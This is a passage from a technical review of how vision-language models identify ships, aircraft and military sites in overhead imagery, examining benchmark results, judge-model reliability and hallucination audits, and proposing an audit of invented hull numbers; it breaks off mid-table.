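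Super-resolution has given better results on number plates. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, used a road camera in Brazil to photograph the same plates from far away and close up. A plate reader got every character right on 2.2 per cent of the distant images, 20.2 per cent after super-resolution with Real-ESRGAN, and 85.2 per cent of the close-up images. Super-resolution can evidently make faint traces of characters easier for a program to read, but about four in five of the sharpened plates still had at least one error. That may be good enough for police to narrow a search, but not for naming a ship from its hull number.

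Super-resolution might also help VICoT by spreading a small hull number over more of the vision encoder's patches, but plain enlargement does that too, without adding new edges. Wang and colleagues don't show what the model would have reported from a plain enlargement of the data record's image, so it isn't clear whether super-resolution revealed the "41" or helped to create it.

### Training a smaller model on GPT-4o's transcripts

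Wang and colleagues wanted a version of VICoT small enough to run on modest hardware. They ran GPT-4o as the agent on 364 HRSC images and saved its reasoning, tool calls and conclusions as about 4,400 sequences, roughly 12 per image. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B on these sequences to imitate GPT-4o.

If GPT-4o wrote that "41" was clearly visible when it wasn't, this training makes the smaller model more likely to write the same thing in similar circumstances. The smaller model replaces the language model in the loop, so it works from descriptions and can't check the image for the error. With about 12 sequences per image, the same error may also recur many times in the training data.

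The smaller model can also learn a habit that carries over to ships it never saw in training. In the transcripts, the agent starts with a deliberately vague description, uses some tools and then gives a confident answer. A model trained on enough of these may learn to be confident simply because it has used tools, whatever the results were.

Removing the errors beforehand would have required an independent check, and Wang and colleagues don't describe one for names, numbers or dates. HRSC2016's labels contain no hull numbers, and its ship types may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues write that they had difficulty recognising all the ship types and could not afford an expert.

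### What the evaluation measured

VICoT's headline accuracy is the share of tool calls in which the agent chose the expected tool. It is 92.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 88.6 per cent with the smaller model, compared with 68.8 per cent for GPT-4o outside the VICoT framework. The measure does not include coordinates, so an agent that crops the wrong end of the ship scores the same as one that crops the hull number.

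GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, gave the GPT-4o version 91.0 out of 100. Part of that score was for how well the reasoning matched the image, but the printed prompt gives GPT-4.1 only a written description of the image. Three experienced analysts rated whether each tool call was sensible and complete, and their scores averaged 95.7. On another measure, which compared the sequence of tool calls with a reference sequence, the smaller model scored 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4o scored 0.95. GPT-4o generated the dataset, so it probably wrote the reference sequences too. If it did, a model could raise its score by copying GPT-4o's mistakes.

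Wang and colleagues also tested VICoT on existing sets of questions about overhead images. Some questions asked whether an area was rural or urban, or whether a particular object was present. The GPT-4o version averaged 94.0 per cent on the low-resolution set and 92.3 per cent on the high-resolution one, but scored only 32.7 and 24.6 per cent on two sets of very large images, which demand finer detail. The paper reports no score for ship names or hull numbers, so these figures don't measure how often VICoT identifies a ship correctly.

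The paper's section on errors covers failed tool calls, such as wrong file paths and invalid crop coordinates. In one case, after a crop failed, the agent tried to get the image's dimensions by using the object detector to find "image size". The tools return an error message when a file is missing, so the agent can try to correct itself, but they return no such message when a number is too blurred to read.

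## Recognition tests on aircraft, ships and military sites

Wang and colleagues scored VICoT's choice of tools, but not the ship names in its reports. In a recognition test, the testers know the right name for each image and count how often the model gives it. The main published tests cover aircraft, military sites and warships. They test whether the model can name a type, such as bomber or destroyer, but not a ship class or hull number.

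### Aircraft without a scale

*AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model* (Tanner, 2026) describes a test of nine general models on 300 small satellite images from RarePlanes. Tanner is a vice-president at the data company Innodata. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast. The researchers asked each one, without training it for the task, to count the aircraft and sort them into seven categories. The full study appeared in a Springer conference series.

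Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on counting, at nearly 88 per cent, while most models scored 74 to 80 per cent. It also scored highest on classification, but at only about 55 per cent. Most of the others scored between 25 and 33 per cent.

Random guessing among seven categories would score about 14 per cent, so most models beat chance, but they may not have beaten a model that answered "small civil transport" every time. Small civil transports are the most common aircraft in RarePlanes and bombers the rarest, according to *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* (2023). That model's score would equal the share of small civil transports among the 300 images, which Tanner doesn't give. With so few images, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the ranking within the 25 to 33 per cent group means little.

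One of the worst confusions was between large and small civil transports, which RarePlanes distinguishes by wingspan. Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues explain in *RarePlanes* (2020) that annotators marked the nose, tail and wingtips of each aircraft, and that the distances between these marks were converted to metres using the known ground sample distance of 0.31 to 0.39 m. The nine models did not have the ground sample distance. At 0.3 m per pixel, a Cessna 152 with a wingspan of 10 m is 33 pixels across, and an airliner with a wingspan of 60 m is 200. If the scale is unknown, an aircraft 200 pixels across could be the airliner at 0.3 m per pixel or the Cessna at 0.05 m per pixel.

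Shape and nearby objects also help distinguish small civil aircraft from airliners. Many small civil aircraft have straight wings and propellers, while airliners have swept wings and jet engines, and a parked car or runway marking gives a rough idea of size. Tanner's scores don't show how much of the confusion came from the missing scale, though his team has since studied prompts that state the scale.

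Tanner goes further and blames the gap between counting and naming on the architecture of current models rather than on data. He thinks these models lack an internal model of the physical world. An older result makes that hard to accept. Shermeyer and colleagues trained a conventional object detector, which has no such world model, on real RarePlanes images. It scored 97 out of 100 on mAP50, a standard measure of detection quality, for finding aircraft, and 92 when it also had to sort civil aircraft into three sizes. After training on simulated images alone, it scored 59 on the sorting task.

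The detector worked at nearly the same scale throughout, so it could learn that more pixels mean a bigger aircraft. Its score isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of the nine models, which had seven categories to choose from. Still, the right training data evidently helped a lot.

The newest models count objects well. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3 per cent. But this is a general counting test, and models do not have to name what they count. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well models released since mid-2026 name objects in overhead images, so it is unclear how far they have improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55 per cent.

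### Naming a military site and rejecting an absent one

In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 43 vision-language models on a collection of 10,738 overhead images of military-related scenes from 24 countries. In one task, the model picks the broad kind of site: airport, barracks, launch site, port, radar facility or training ground. In another, it picks from 57 narrower kinds, such as a PAVE PAWS early-warning radar. In the hallucination detection task, it answers questions about facilities that annotators had marked as absent, mixed with questions about facilities that are present. In a separate task, it judges whether particular objects are in the image.

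| Model | Broad kind of site (%) | Narrow kind of site (%) | Hallucination detection (%) | Object present or not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.7 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 77.2 | 94.4 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 87.4 | 74.8 |
| Grok-4.1 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 91.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 41.2 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 65.5 | 62.3 | 99.4 | 51.5 |
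| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-1.8B | 56.1 | 24.3 | 94.2 | 47.6 |

The small InternLM model shows that the ability to name a site has little to do with the ability to detect hallucinations. It scored 24 per cent on narrow kinds of site, which is about what guessing would give, since most questions in RRS-10K have four options. But it scored 94 per cent on hallucination detection, more than Gemini-3-Flash, the best model at naming.

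A model can easily reject some facilities that are absent from an image. For example, it can rule out a submarine pier in an image of an inland radar station because there is no water. To name the station, it has to tell one kind of radar from another, or from a missile launcher, so it can misidentify the radar even after correctly rejecting the pier. A high score on hallucination detection is therefore no reason to trust the names a model gives to objects that are present.

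Some of the high scores may also come from a tendency to answer "no". Lai and colleagues don't report what proportion of the hallucination questions are about absent facilities. If nearly all of them are, a model that always answers "no" would score nearly 100 per cent. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking fits that pattern, with 99 per cent on hallucination detection but only 52 per cent on questions about whether an object is present. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 scored 86 per cent or more on both, which a bias towards "no" would not easily produce.

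The wording of the hallucination questions also matters because each one names a facility and encourages a yes answer, much as Penn's question about military activity did with the school at Minab. A model that correctly answers no may still give a false name when a user asks only what the image shows.

The questions most relevant to false attribution are about a facility's attributes, including whether it is civilian, military or dual-use. Phi-3-Vision, a small model from 2024, scored highest on them at 97 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5.4. That result is suspicious because Phi-3-Vision scored only 33 per cent on broad kinds of site. RRS-10K consists of military-related scenes, so a model that usually answers "military" could score very well. Detecting this bias would require a set of ordinary schools and factories, which RRS-10K doesn't have.

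A correct name also doesn't show that the model based it on the right object. Gemini-3-Flash and many of the Qwen models scored zero when they had to draw a box around an object described in words. So many exact zeros from capable models suggest a mismatch in coordinate format more than a failure to locate the objects, so the scores don't establish whether the models had found the right ones.

### How far to trust the GPT-5.4 figure

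GPT-5.4 came last of the five proprietary models on narrow kinds of site, 36 points behind the older GPT-4o, even though its role in writing the test ought to have helped it. Lai and colleagues used it to draft questions, reasoning and answers, which people then reviewed, and to write the hallucination questions.

GPT-5.4's image descriptions had the highest BLEU-4 score of all 43 models, meaning they shared the most four-word sequences with the reference descriptions, as one would expect if GPT-5.4 had also drafted the references. But they had the lowest BERTScore, which compares meaning, at 59.6, while every other model scored above 75. The same descriptions are very unlikely to rank first on one measure and last on the other. The likeliest explanation is that the researchers ran or scored GPT-5.4 differently from the other models, so its 41 per cent is weak evidence that it names sites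 worse than older models do.

The results table has other faults. For all five proprietary models, the score for calculating areas matches the overall average to two decimal places. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, two unrelated models, have identical scores on 18 of 19 tasks, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B shares six of those scores. The scores quoted above are not among the repeats, but the repeats suggest that nobody checked the table carefully. Large gaps, such as the one between naming and rejection, are more reliable than differences of a few points.

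### Cruisers, destroyers and frigates

*IFShip* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted LLaVA, an open general model, to identify types of ship, training it on 16,876 pictures from image search engines such as Google and Baidu. The pictures covered 16 types of ship and scenes with no ship. The resulting model, also called IFShip, classified 85.4 per cent of 2,053 test pictures correctly. Conventional image classifiers trained on the same pictures scored 71 to 82 per cent.

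Guo and colleagues also let IFShip reject images it classed as unsuitable. It rejected 398 and identified 94.0 per cent of the rest correctly. By their figures, the rejections removed about 200 wrong answers and almost as many correct ones.

On 4,534 satellite images from a public collection, IFShip scored 67.0 per cent, while the conventional classifiers scored between 26 and 40 per cent. IFShip misnamed a third of the images but declined none of them as unsuitable.

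According to Guo and colleagues, cruisers, destroyers and frigates are the types that systems confuse most easily. When the conventional classifiers labelled a ship in the web pictures a destroyer, they were right only 29 to 61 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for IFShip. The three types look alike, and the knowledge base used in IFShip's training lists the same distinguishing features for all of them: a gun turret, phased-array radar, a vertical launch system for missiles and a helicopter deck. If IFShip's output cites a turret and a launch system as the reasons for labelling a ship a destroyer, those reasons apply equally to a cruiser or a frigate.

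Size might help to tell cruisers from destroyers, but the software resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and the model gets no scale, as in the aircraft test. The labels are also partly a matter of convention. The US Navy ordered its Ticonderoga class as destroyers and reclassified them as cruisers before the first one entered service.

Guo and colleagues publish two scores per type instead of a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model gave each possible name to each true type. Readers can use these scores to reconstruct part of the matrix for the satellite images. The reliability score counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1 when a model answers with full confidence, as IFShip did for every satellite image. If IFShip names a share r of destroyers correctly, its average reliability score is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. Its published score of 4.94 per cent for destroyers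 gives r = 52.5 per cent, or 574 of 1,094.

The other score, which Guo and colleagues call accuracy, must measure a different share, because it is 91.99 per cent for destroyers. That figure matches the proportion of IFShip's "destroyer" answers that were right, 574 out of 624. The same calculation works for the other types, and the resulting counts give the published overall score.

| True type | Satellite images | IFShip named correctly | Times IFShip gave this name |
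|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier | 933 | 914 (98%) | 1,133 |
| Cruiser | 607 | 332 (55%) | 356 |
| Destroyer | 1,094 | 574 (52%) | 624 |
| Frigate | 88 | 68 (77%) | 68 |
| Landing ship | 394 | 60 (15%) | 60 |
| Container ship | 455 | 453 (99.6%) | 460 |
| Yacht | 963 | 638 (66%) | 639 |
| All | 4,534 | 3,039 (67%) | 3,340 |

IFShip misnamed 520 destroyers, but across the whole collection it wrongly answered "cruiser" only 24 times and "frigate" never, while it wrongly answered "aircraft carrier" 219 times. These counts don't fit the usual explanation that models confuse similar warships. Most of IFShip's errors, 1,194 out of 1,495, were answers outside the seven types in the collection. It had also learned labels for other types, including depot ship, icebreaker and amphibious assault ship.

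Some of these errors may reflect differences in labelling. Guo and colleagues matched the public collection's categories to their own, and "landing ship" and "amphibious assault ship" overlap in ordinary use. This overlap might explain part of the 15 per cent for landing ships, but it is less likely to explain the result for destroyers.

The text used in training made a large difference. A second version of IFShip, trained on the same pictures with simpler dialogues, scored only 31.8 per cent on the satellite images. By the same arithmetic, it answered "aircraft carrier" for 2,387 images, more than half of the total, though only 933 showed one.

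GPT-4 wrote the better dialogues from text descriptions without seeing the pictures, under instructions to proceed "as though both the User and Assistant are viewing the image". In the printed example, the dialogue says that the profiles of escorting ships are visible, which neither of the two descriptions mentions. Eight people with knowledge of ships reviewed the material, and the picture may well contain escorts, but the method still trains another model to imitate dialogue about details that GPT-4 couldn't see.

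### General models on ship images

Guo and colleagues compared IFShip with general models on describing the same web pictures and answering questions about them, some of which asked for the type of ship. With GPT-4 as judge, 76.9 per cent of IFShip's descriptions passed, compared with 32.4 per cent of those from Bunny, the best general model on this task. On the questions, IFShip scored 40.1 per cent and the best general model, a version of MoE-LLaVA, scored 29.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues didn't run the general models through their classification test.

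The comparison gives IFShip an advantage because GPT-4 drafted both the reference answers and IFShip's training material, so IFShip had been trained on the expected style. The results also depend heavily on which model does the judging. GPT-3.5 passed 70.7 per cent of Bunny's descriptions, more than twice as many as GPT-4 did. All the general models were small and open, and much weaker than the commercial models of 2026.

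When asked about flags in pictures that had none, several of the models described flags, and MiniGPT-4 gave wrong details such as the number of stars. Because a flag implies a country, an invented one can directly lead someone to attribute the subject of the picture to the wrong country.

General training on overhead images did not help much. GeoChat, a model built for such images, passed only 20.0 per cent of the time when GPT-4 judged its descriptions. *Semantic-Aware Ship Detection with Vision-Language Integration* (2025) suggests this is because these models learn mostly from data about whole scenes, with little detail about particular kinds of ship.

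### What a list of names hides

Most of these tests give the model the possible names, so even a model that recognises nothing can get some answers right by guessing. If a model recognises the subject in a share k of the images and guesses among four options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's score of 41 per cent on narrowly defined types of site corresponds to recognising about 22 per cent of them, and Gemini-3-Flash's 88 per cent corresponds to about 84 per cent.

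The choice of wrong options also affects how hard a multiple-choice test is. For RRS-10K, Lai and colleagues used a program to rank possible answers by how well they matched each image. They discarded the worst matches as too easy and the best as too confusing, but always kept the correct answer. Experts then replaced options that were still too ambiguous. This makes the questions fairer, but it removes some of the names a model would be most likely to get wrong in practice, where an analyst may need to tell a tanker from a transport with the same airframe.

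Recognition tests also tend to reward guessing over declining to answer. One RRS-10K task covers a random part of the image and tests whether the model can still identify the target. If the covered part held the only evidence, the best answer would be that the image no longer shows enough to identify the target, but only answers that match the original label are scored as correct.

The form of the question can change a model's score. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) studied similar-looking categories outside overhead imagery. They replaced naming with a series of questions about the picture, so the model didn't have to produce the name itself, and also changed how the model attends to the image. This combined method consistently beat the previous best. A good multiple-choice score may therefore overstate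 how well the same model would do if it had to produce the name.

Above all, a list of options prevents invention. A model choosing between "cruiser", "destroyer", "frigate" and "landing ship" can be wrong, but it can't add a ship class, a hull number and a home port, as it could in answer to an open question. IFShip's results on satellite images suggest how many errors a list can hide. If Guo and colleagues had offered only the seven types in the collection, IFShip could not have given any of those 1,194 answers. It would have had to choose one of the seven each time, and some of those choices would have been right by luck.

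## Audits of free answers about overhead images

In an audit, the model answers in its own words, without a list of names, and judges, either people or other models, look for statements that the image does not support. A recognition test scores only one name per image, but an audit can also catch an invented hull number that follows a correct ship type, and even a correct name that the image could not have shown. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for pictures in general, count text as a hallucination if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be". Under those rules, a model may say a street is in Paris if the Eiffel Tower is in view, but may not say an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand.

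An audit's result depends heavily on whether the judges count statements or whole answers. Suppose each answer contains nine statements and 5 per cent of statements are unsupported. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, of the answers contain at least one unsupported statement. The two main audits of answers about overhead images, both from early 2026, count whole answers.

### RSHBench

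In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RSHBench from 371 pairs of an overhead image and a question, taken from existing collections and balanced across topics such as colour, shape, number and position. Each model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. The researchers prompted it to rely only on visible evidence, say when the image was not enough, and not mention functions or intentions it could not observe. Few users give such strict instructions, so the same models may invent more in ordinary use.

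Three models judged every response: Gemini-3-pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max. They received the image, the question, a reference answer and the response. If at least two of them found an unsupported statement, the response counted as a hallucination. A wrong answer did not count automatically. The judges also tagged the kinds of error, and one response could have several tags:

- **Wrong object:** the response claims that an object or category is present or absent without support.
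- **Wrong attribute:** it misstates a colour, shape, size, count or material.
- **Wrong place:** it misstates where things are in relation to each other.
- **Invalid reasoning:** it uses false premises or steps that don't follow.
- **Semantic over-attribution:** it gives something a role or function that the image cannot show.

Two further tags, for unjustified causes and self-contradiction, each applied to less than 4 per cent of any model's responses.

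| Model | Any hallucination (%) | Wrong object (%) | Wrong attribute (%) | Wrong place (%) | Invalid reasoning (%) | Over-attribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61 | 44 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 11 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52 | 36 | 26 | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| GeoZero | 50 | 33 | 34 | 16 | 28 | 18 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50 | 35 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 33 | 32 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
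| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48 | 26 | 29 | 14 | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 30 | 27 | 11 | 19 | 11 |

With 371 questions, each overall rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the order of the lower six models means little. GeoZero, a model built for overhead images, did no better than the general models. RADAR, a zooming method from the same paper, lowered its rate to 39 per cent.

RSHBench's closest measure of false attribution is its over-attribution rate, which ranged from 9 to 18 per cent. It covers any unsupported role or function, not only military ones. The rate also depends on which models act as judges, because a tag counted if any judge that had flagged the response applied it. In a second run, Gemini-3-pro applied this tag to 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's responses, while GPT-5.2 applied it to 6.5 per cent and Qwen3-max to 12.4 per cent. The combined rate was 12.7 per cent, almost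 the same as Qwen3-max's alone.

The group later used these categories to train models (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*). Their scoring treats over-attribution as the mildest error, giving it a severity of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for a wrong object. That would not suit a military user, for whom mistaking a school for a barracks could matter far more than reporting a shed that does not exist.

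### How reliable the judges were

Liu and colleagues tested each judge by comparing it with the other two on responses where those two agreed. GPT-5.2 matched the other two 93 per cent of the time, Qwen3-max 90 per cent and Gemini-3-pro 79 per cent. The test leaves out every response on which the other two judges disagreed, and those are probably the hard ones, although Liu and colleagues call the test conservative.

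The three judges split on about 31 per cent of responses, based on how often each agreed with the majority. Gemini-3-pro voted against the other two on 18.9 per cent of responses, Qwen3-max on 6.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 on 5.2 per cent. These rates can be added because only one judge can be in the minority at a time.

Judge models can also agree and still be wrong. In a spot check, people labelled 100 randomly chosen responses. GPT-5.2 matched their labels on 95, Qwen3-max on 75 and Gemini-3-pro on 67. The sample may have been harder to judge than average, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max must have disagreed on at least 20 of the 100, compared with about 12 per cent of all responses.

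The paper gives no such score for the majority vote, which produced the published rates. Given the three judges' scores, the vote could have matched people on anywhere from 70 to all 100 of the responses. GPT-5.2 alone may well have been a better judge than the vote. Its hallucination rates for the eight models range from 49 to 64 per cent, slightly above the published ones, so the finding that about half the responses contain a hallucination doesn't depend on the two weaker judges.

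### Why a small model from 2023 matched GPT-4o

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The vote flagged 177 of its responses and 176 of GPT-4o's. The similar counts are surprising because the two models differ so much in age and ability.

The choice of judge explains only a little of this. Gemini-3-pro flagged 67 per cent of LLaVA's responses and 46 per cent of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5.2, the judge closest to the human labels, flagged 49 per cent of LLaVA's and 51 per cent of GPT-4o's, and Qwen3-max flagged 49 per cent of each.

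GPT-4o could be far more reliable per statement than LLaVA and still have the same share of responses with errors, if its responses were much longer. A response with two statements, each with a 27 per cent chance of being unsupported, has a 47 per cent chance of containing an error, and so does a response with eight statements that each have a 7.6 per cent chance. Liu and colleagues report no answer lengths, so this is only a possibility, and the tags give it little support. Long responses with many claims should contain more kinds of error, but GPT-4o's flagged responses averaged 2.1 tags and LLaVA's 2.5. LLaVA's bad responses therefore seem to have been somewhat worse, a difference that the share of flagged responses doesn't measure.

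Caution is unlikely to explain the tie. LLaVA would have to be the more cautious model, avoiding errors by saying that the image was not enough to answer the question. In RSHalluEval, the other main audit, experts found that LLaVA often gave wrong answers about whether an object was present.

The most likely explanation is that many of the questions were too hard for both models. The models are about equally inaccurate on two of the collections the questions came from. GPT-4o scores 25.7 per cent on LRS-VQA and 28.2 per cent on MME-RealWorld-RS, and LLaVA scores 25.0 and 29.3 per cent. GPT-4o is clearly ahead only on LHRS-Bench, by 66 per cent to 47. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues report 21 per cent for GPT-4o on MME-RealWorld-RS and 39 per cent for a slightly newer LLaVA. If neither model can make out the small object a question asks about, GPT-4o's greater general knowledge doesn't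 help it much. This explanation is also an inference, because the group doesn't report accuracy on the 371 questions.

### RSHalluEval

The other audit, *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, February 2026), has 2,023 questions with reference answers and divides errors into two levels. Object-level errors concern whether an object exists, its attributes and its relation to other objects. Image-level errors concern the scene as a whole or the type of image, such as its resolution or whether it is in colour. The published scores imply 1,719 object-level questions (859 on existence, 648 on attributes and 212 on relations) and 304 image-level ones (160 on scenes and 144 on image attributes).

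An error about the image as a whole can lead to a false identification. In one example, a model described a greyscale image as a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

Three experts wrote 1,080 of the questions and made many of them deliberately misleading. A question may ask where a ship is in an image with no ship, or ask for the colour or number of something that isn't there. Users who don't know what an image shows can easily ask such questions, and a model that accepts the premise has to invent an answer.

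The experts then scored 300 randomly chosen answers from each model. An answer earned 1 if it was free of hallucinations and 0 if it contained an obvious one. It earned 0.5 if it didn't fully match the reference and the image was too coarse for the expert to decide. An invented hull number could therefore earn half a point, even though a model should not give a hull number when the image is too coarse to confirm it.

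| Model | Experts, all questions (%) | Experts, object existence (%) | Experts, object attributes (%) | Qwen-VL-Max, all questions (%) | Small checker, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 69 | 87 | 52 | 64 | 76 |
| VHM | 68 | 75 | 49 | 61 | 74 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68 | 74 | 57 | 70 | 87 |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 67 | 79 | 49 | 63 | 73 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53 | 56 | 49 | 50 | 71 |
| GeoChat | 44 | 42 | 38 | 40 | 69 |
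| LHRS-Bot | 36 | 43 | 29 | 37 | 56 |

These are hallucination-free rates, so higher is better. By the experts' scores, every model was better at detecting whether an object was present than at describing it. This suggests that models may do poorly on fine details such as hull numbers. The first four models are too close to rank. Two of them, mPLUG-Owl3 and Qwen2-VL, are general models, while GeoChat and LHRS-Bot, which were trained for overhead images, came last.

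Two automated judges also scored every answer. One was Qwen-VL-Max, a large commercial model that was given the reference answers and reasoned step by step. Its overall scores differed from the experts' by an average of 6 per cent of the experts' figure, but the difference was 27 per cent on questions about relations between objects. Because this measure compares totals, wrongly passed answers can cancel out wrongly failed ones and hide the judge's errors.

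Qwen-VL-Max also gave the top rank to Qwen2-VL, a model from its own family. It scored Qwen2-VL nearly 3 points higher than the experts did, but scored five of the other six models lower than the experts did. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it scores would produce this pattern, though with 300 expert scores per model it could also be chance.

The other judge was a small checker that Zhou and colleagues trained to work without reference answers. It graded every model more leniently than the experts did, by 6 to 24 points. In one case, a model described a fast-moving ship leaving a wake in an image with no such ship, and the checker passed the answer. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the misleading question caused the checker's error as well as the model's. They also built a training set, RSHalluShield, to reduce such errors.

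### Names and functions in plain descriptions

Both audits used specific questions, but many users just ask a model to describe an image. In *GeoArbiter*, Li (2026) had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write short descriptions of 3,000 satellite images, with instructions to state only what they could support. A language model that did not see the images then split each description into about nine claims and compared them with the known type of facility and with map records.

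The records contradicted 15 to 18 per cent of claims about a facility's function, 6 to 10 per cent of claims about names, and about 1 per cent of claims about physical surroundings. This is better evidence on false attribution than RSHBench's over-attribution tag, because it covers functions separately and counts every claim.

The audit still misses many invented claims. If the records had nothing on a claim, the judge marked it unverifiable and did not count it as an error. An invented name for a depot missing from the records would be treated this way. The judge marked 52 per cent of one model's claims unverifiable.

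The judge was also too strict in other cases. Two people checked 198 claims and found that only about 60 per cent of those the judge had marked as contradicted really were. They had disagreed on 22 per cent of the claims at first, partly because they had no rule for wrong guesses that the model had hedged. They decided that hedging does not excuse a false claim.

### What the audits leave out

None of these audits includes questions about ship classes or hull numbers. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. Those in RSHBench date from 2023 to 2025 and do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, which led Roboflow's counting test. Outsiders could not easily extend the audits because, according to Li, both RSHBench and RSHalluEval were still unreleased when GeoArbiter was submitted in mid-2026.

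A model judge may also be unable to see the detail it has to check. In RSHBench's second run, Liu and colleagues gave the judges a close-up of the relevant area as well as the full image. Wrong-object tags rose for seven of the eight models, from 41 to 49 per cent for Claude 3.7 and from 36 to 43 per cent for Llama. The judges had probably missed some of these errors when they had only the full image. A majority vote can't correct an error that all three judges miss. They might all accept a hull number whose digits are 1.5 pixels tall, for example, because they can't see anything that contradicts it.

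Finding the exact false word is harder still. In *Aerial Mirage*, Basak, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) published captions of aerial images by two early models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with the false words labelled. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) used 1,232 such captions to test newer models as checkers. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines how many false words a checker finds with how many of its flags are right. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70 when it reasoned first and 51 when it didn't. A checker that flagged nothing would have scored 43, because about half the captions had no false words. Auditors can't yet rely on an off-the-shelf model to tell them whether "112" is the unsupported part of a sentence.

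### An audit of invented hull numbers

Researchers could measure the invention of hull numbers directly, and without a model judge. They would need images of ships whose identity is known from port records or dated photographs. Most of the ships should have sisters with the same deck layout, so that only the number tells them apart. A museum ship like the Midway would be a poor choice, since a model can recognise it in other ways. The researchers would then prepare several versions of each image:

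| Version | What a supported answer can include | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Close crop with a legible deck number | The number | Misreading |
| The same crop, shrunk until the number is illegible | Type, perhaps class | Inventing a number |
| The original crop with the number painted out | Type and class | Naming the ship from its surroundings |
| The original crop with a sister ship's number painted in | The new number | Recalling a name instead of reading |

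Another check would be to use images of ships taken from directly overhead, where the ships have numbers only on their sides, since no number is visible from that angle.

People rather than models should decide which ship numbers are legible. Several readers who don't know the ship or the port would look at exactly the pixels the model receives and write down the digits. If they can't agree on the correct number, it should be treated as illegible.

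Each model would be asked to describe the image and, in a separate conversation, "Which ship is this?" Comparing the answers would show how much asking for a ship's identity leads the model to invent one. Neither prompt should warn against guessing, because most users don't include such a warning.

The main result would be the share of illegible images for which the model states a hull number or a ship's name as fact. Correct guesses would also count as inventions. Hedged answers, such as "possibly 112", need a separate count because the reader can see that they are uncertain. The researchers should also report how many legible numbers the model reads correctly, because a model that never gives a number would otherwise get a perfect score.

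A simple program can find hull numbers and ship names in the answers, and people can settle the unclear cases. No judge has to look at the image again, so the audit avoids relying on judges that share the model's blind spots.

An audit of how often a model invents numbers for ships with illegible markings would need a few hundred different ships. Several versions of one ship's image don't count as independent cases, because a model that recognises the harbour may make the same mistake in all of them. With 400 ships and an invention rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points. If a model invented no numbers for 300 ships, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

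## Why models name what they cannot see

A model may give a false name because the image shows too little, because it has learned from text what to expect, because an early guess shapes the words that follow, or because its training rewarded guessing. Experiments on overhead images have shown the effects of the first two causes. The best evidence that a false statement can override a clear picture comes from ordinary photographs. In answers about overhead images, early and late errors often appear together, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. The claim that training rewards contribute to false names is supported mostly by argument.

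### Too little visual evidence

Liu and colleagues, who built RSHBench, describe two ways a model can lack the evidence it needs. In the first, which they call "cannot find", the model misses the relevant part of the scene. For example, when asked about a deck marking in a harbour several kilometres wide, it may base its answer on the quay and cranes instead. In the second, "cannot see clearly", the model locates the marking, but the marking covers too few pixels to read.

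One way to detect the "cannot find" failure is to measure how widely the model's attention spreads over the image. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. The score is 1 − H / log N, where N is the number of cells in a grid laid over the image and H is the entropy of the attention across those cells. It is 1 if all the attention falls on one cell, 0.5 if it spreads evenly over 10 cells out of 100, and 0 if it spreads evenly over the whole image. A low score means the model's attention is not concentrated on any one part of the image. A high score doesn't show that the attention is on the right part, or that the model can identify what is there.

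RADAR, a zooming method, makes one crop to find the relevant area and another to examine the detail inside it. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, was tested with each crop alone to separate failures to find the area from failures to make out the detail.

| Crops used | Correct on MME-RealWorld-RS (%) | Correct on LHRS-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 65.4 |
| Finding crop only | 39.1 | 66.2 |
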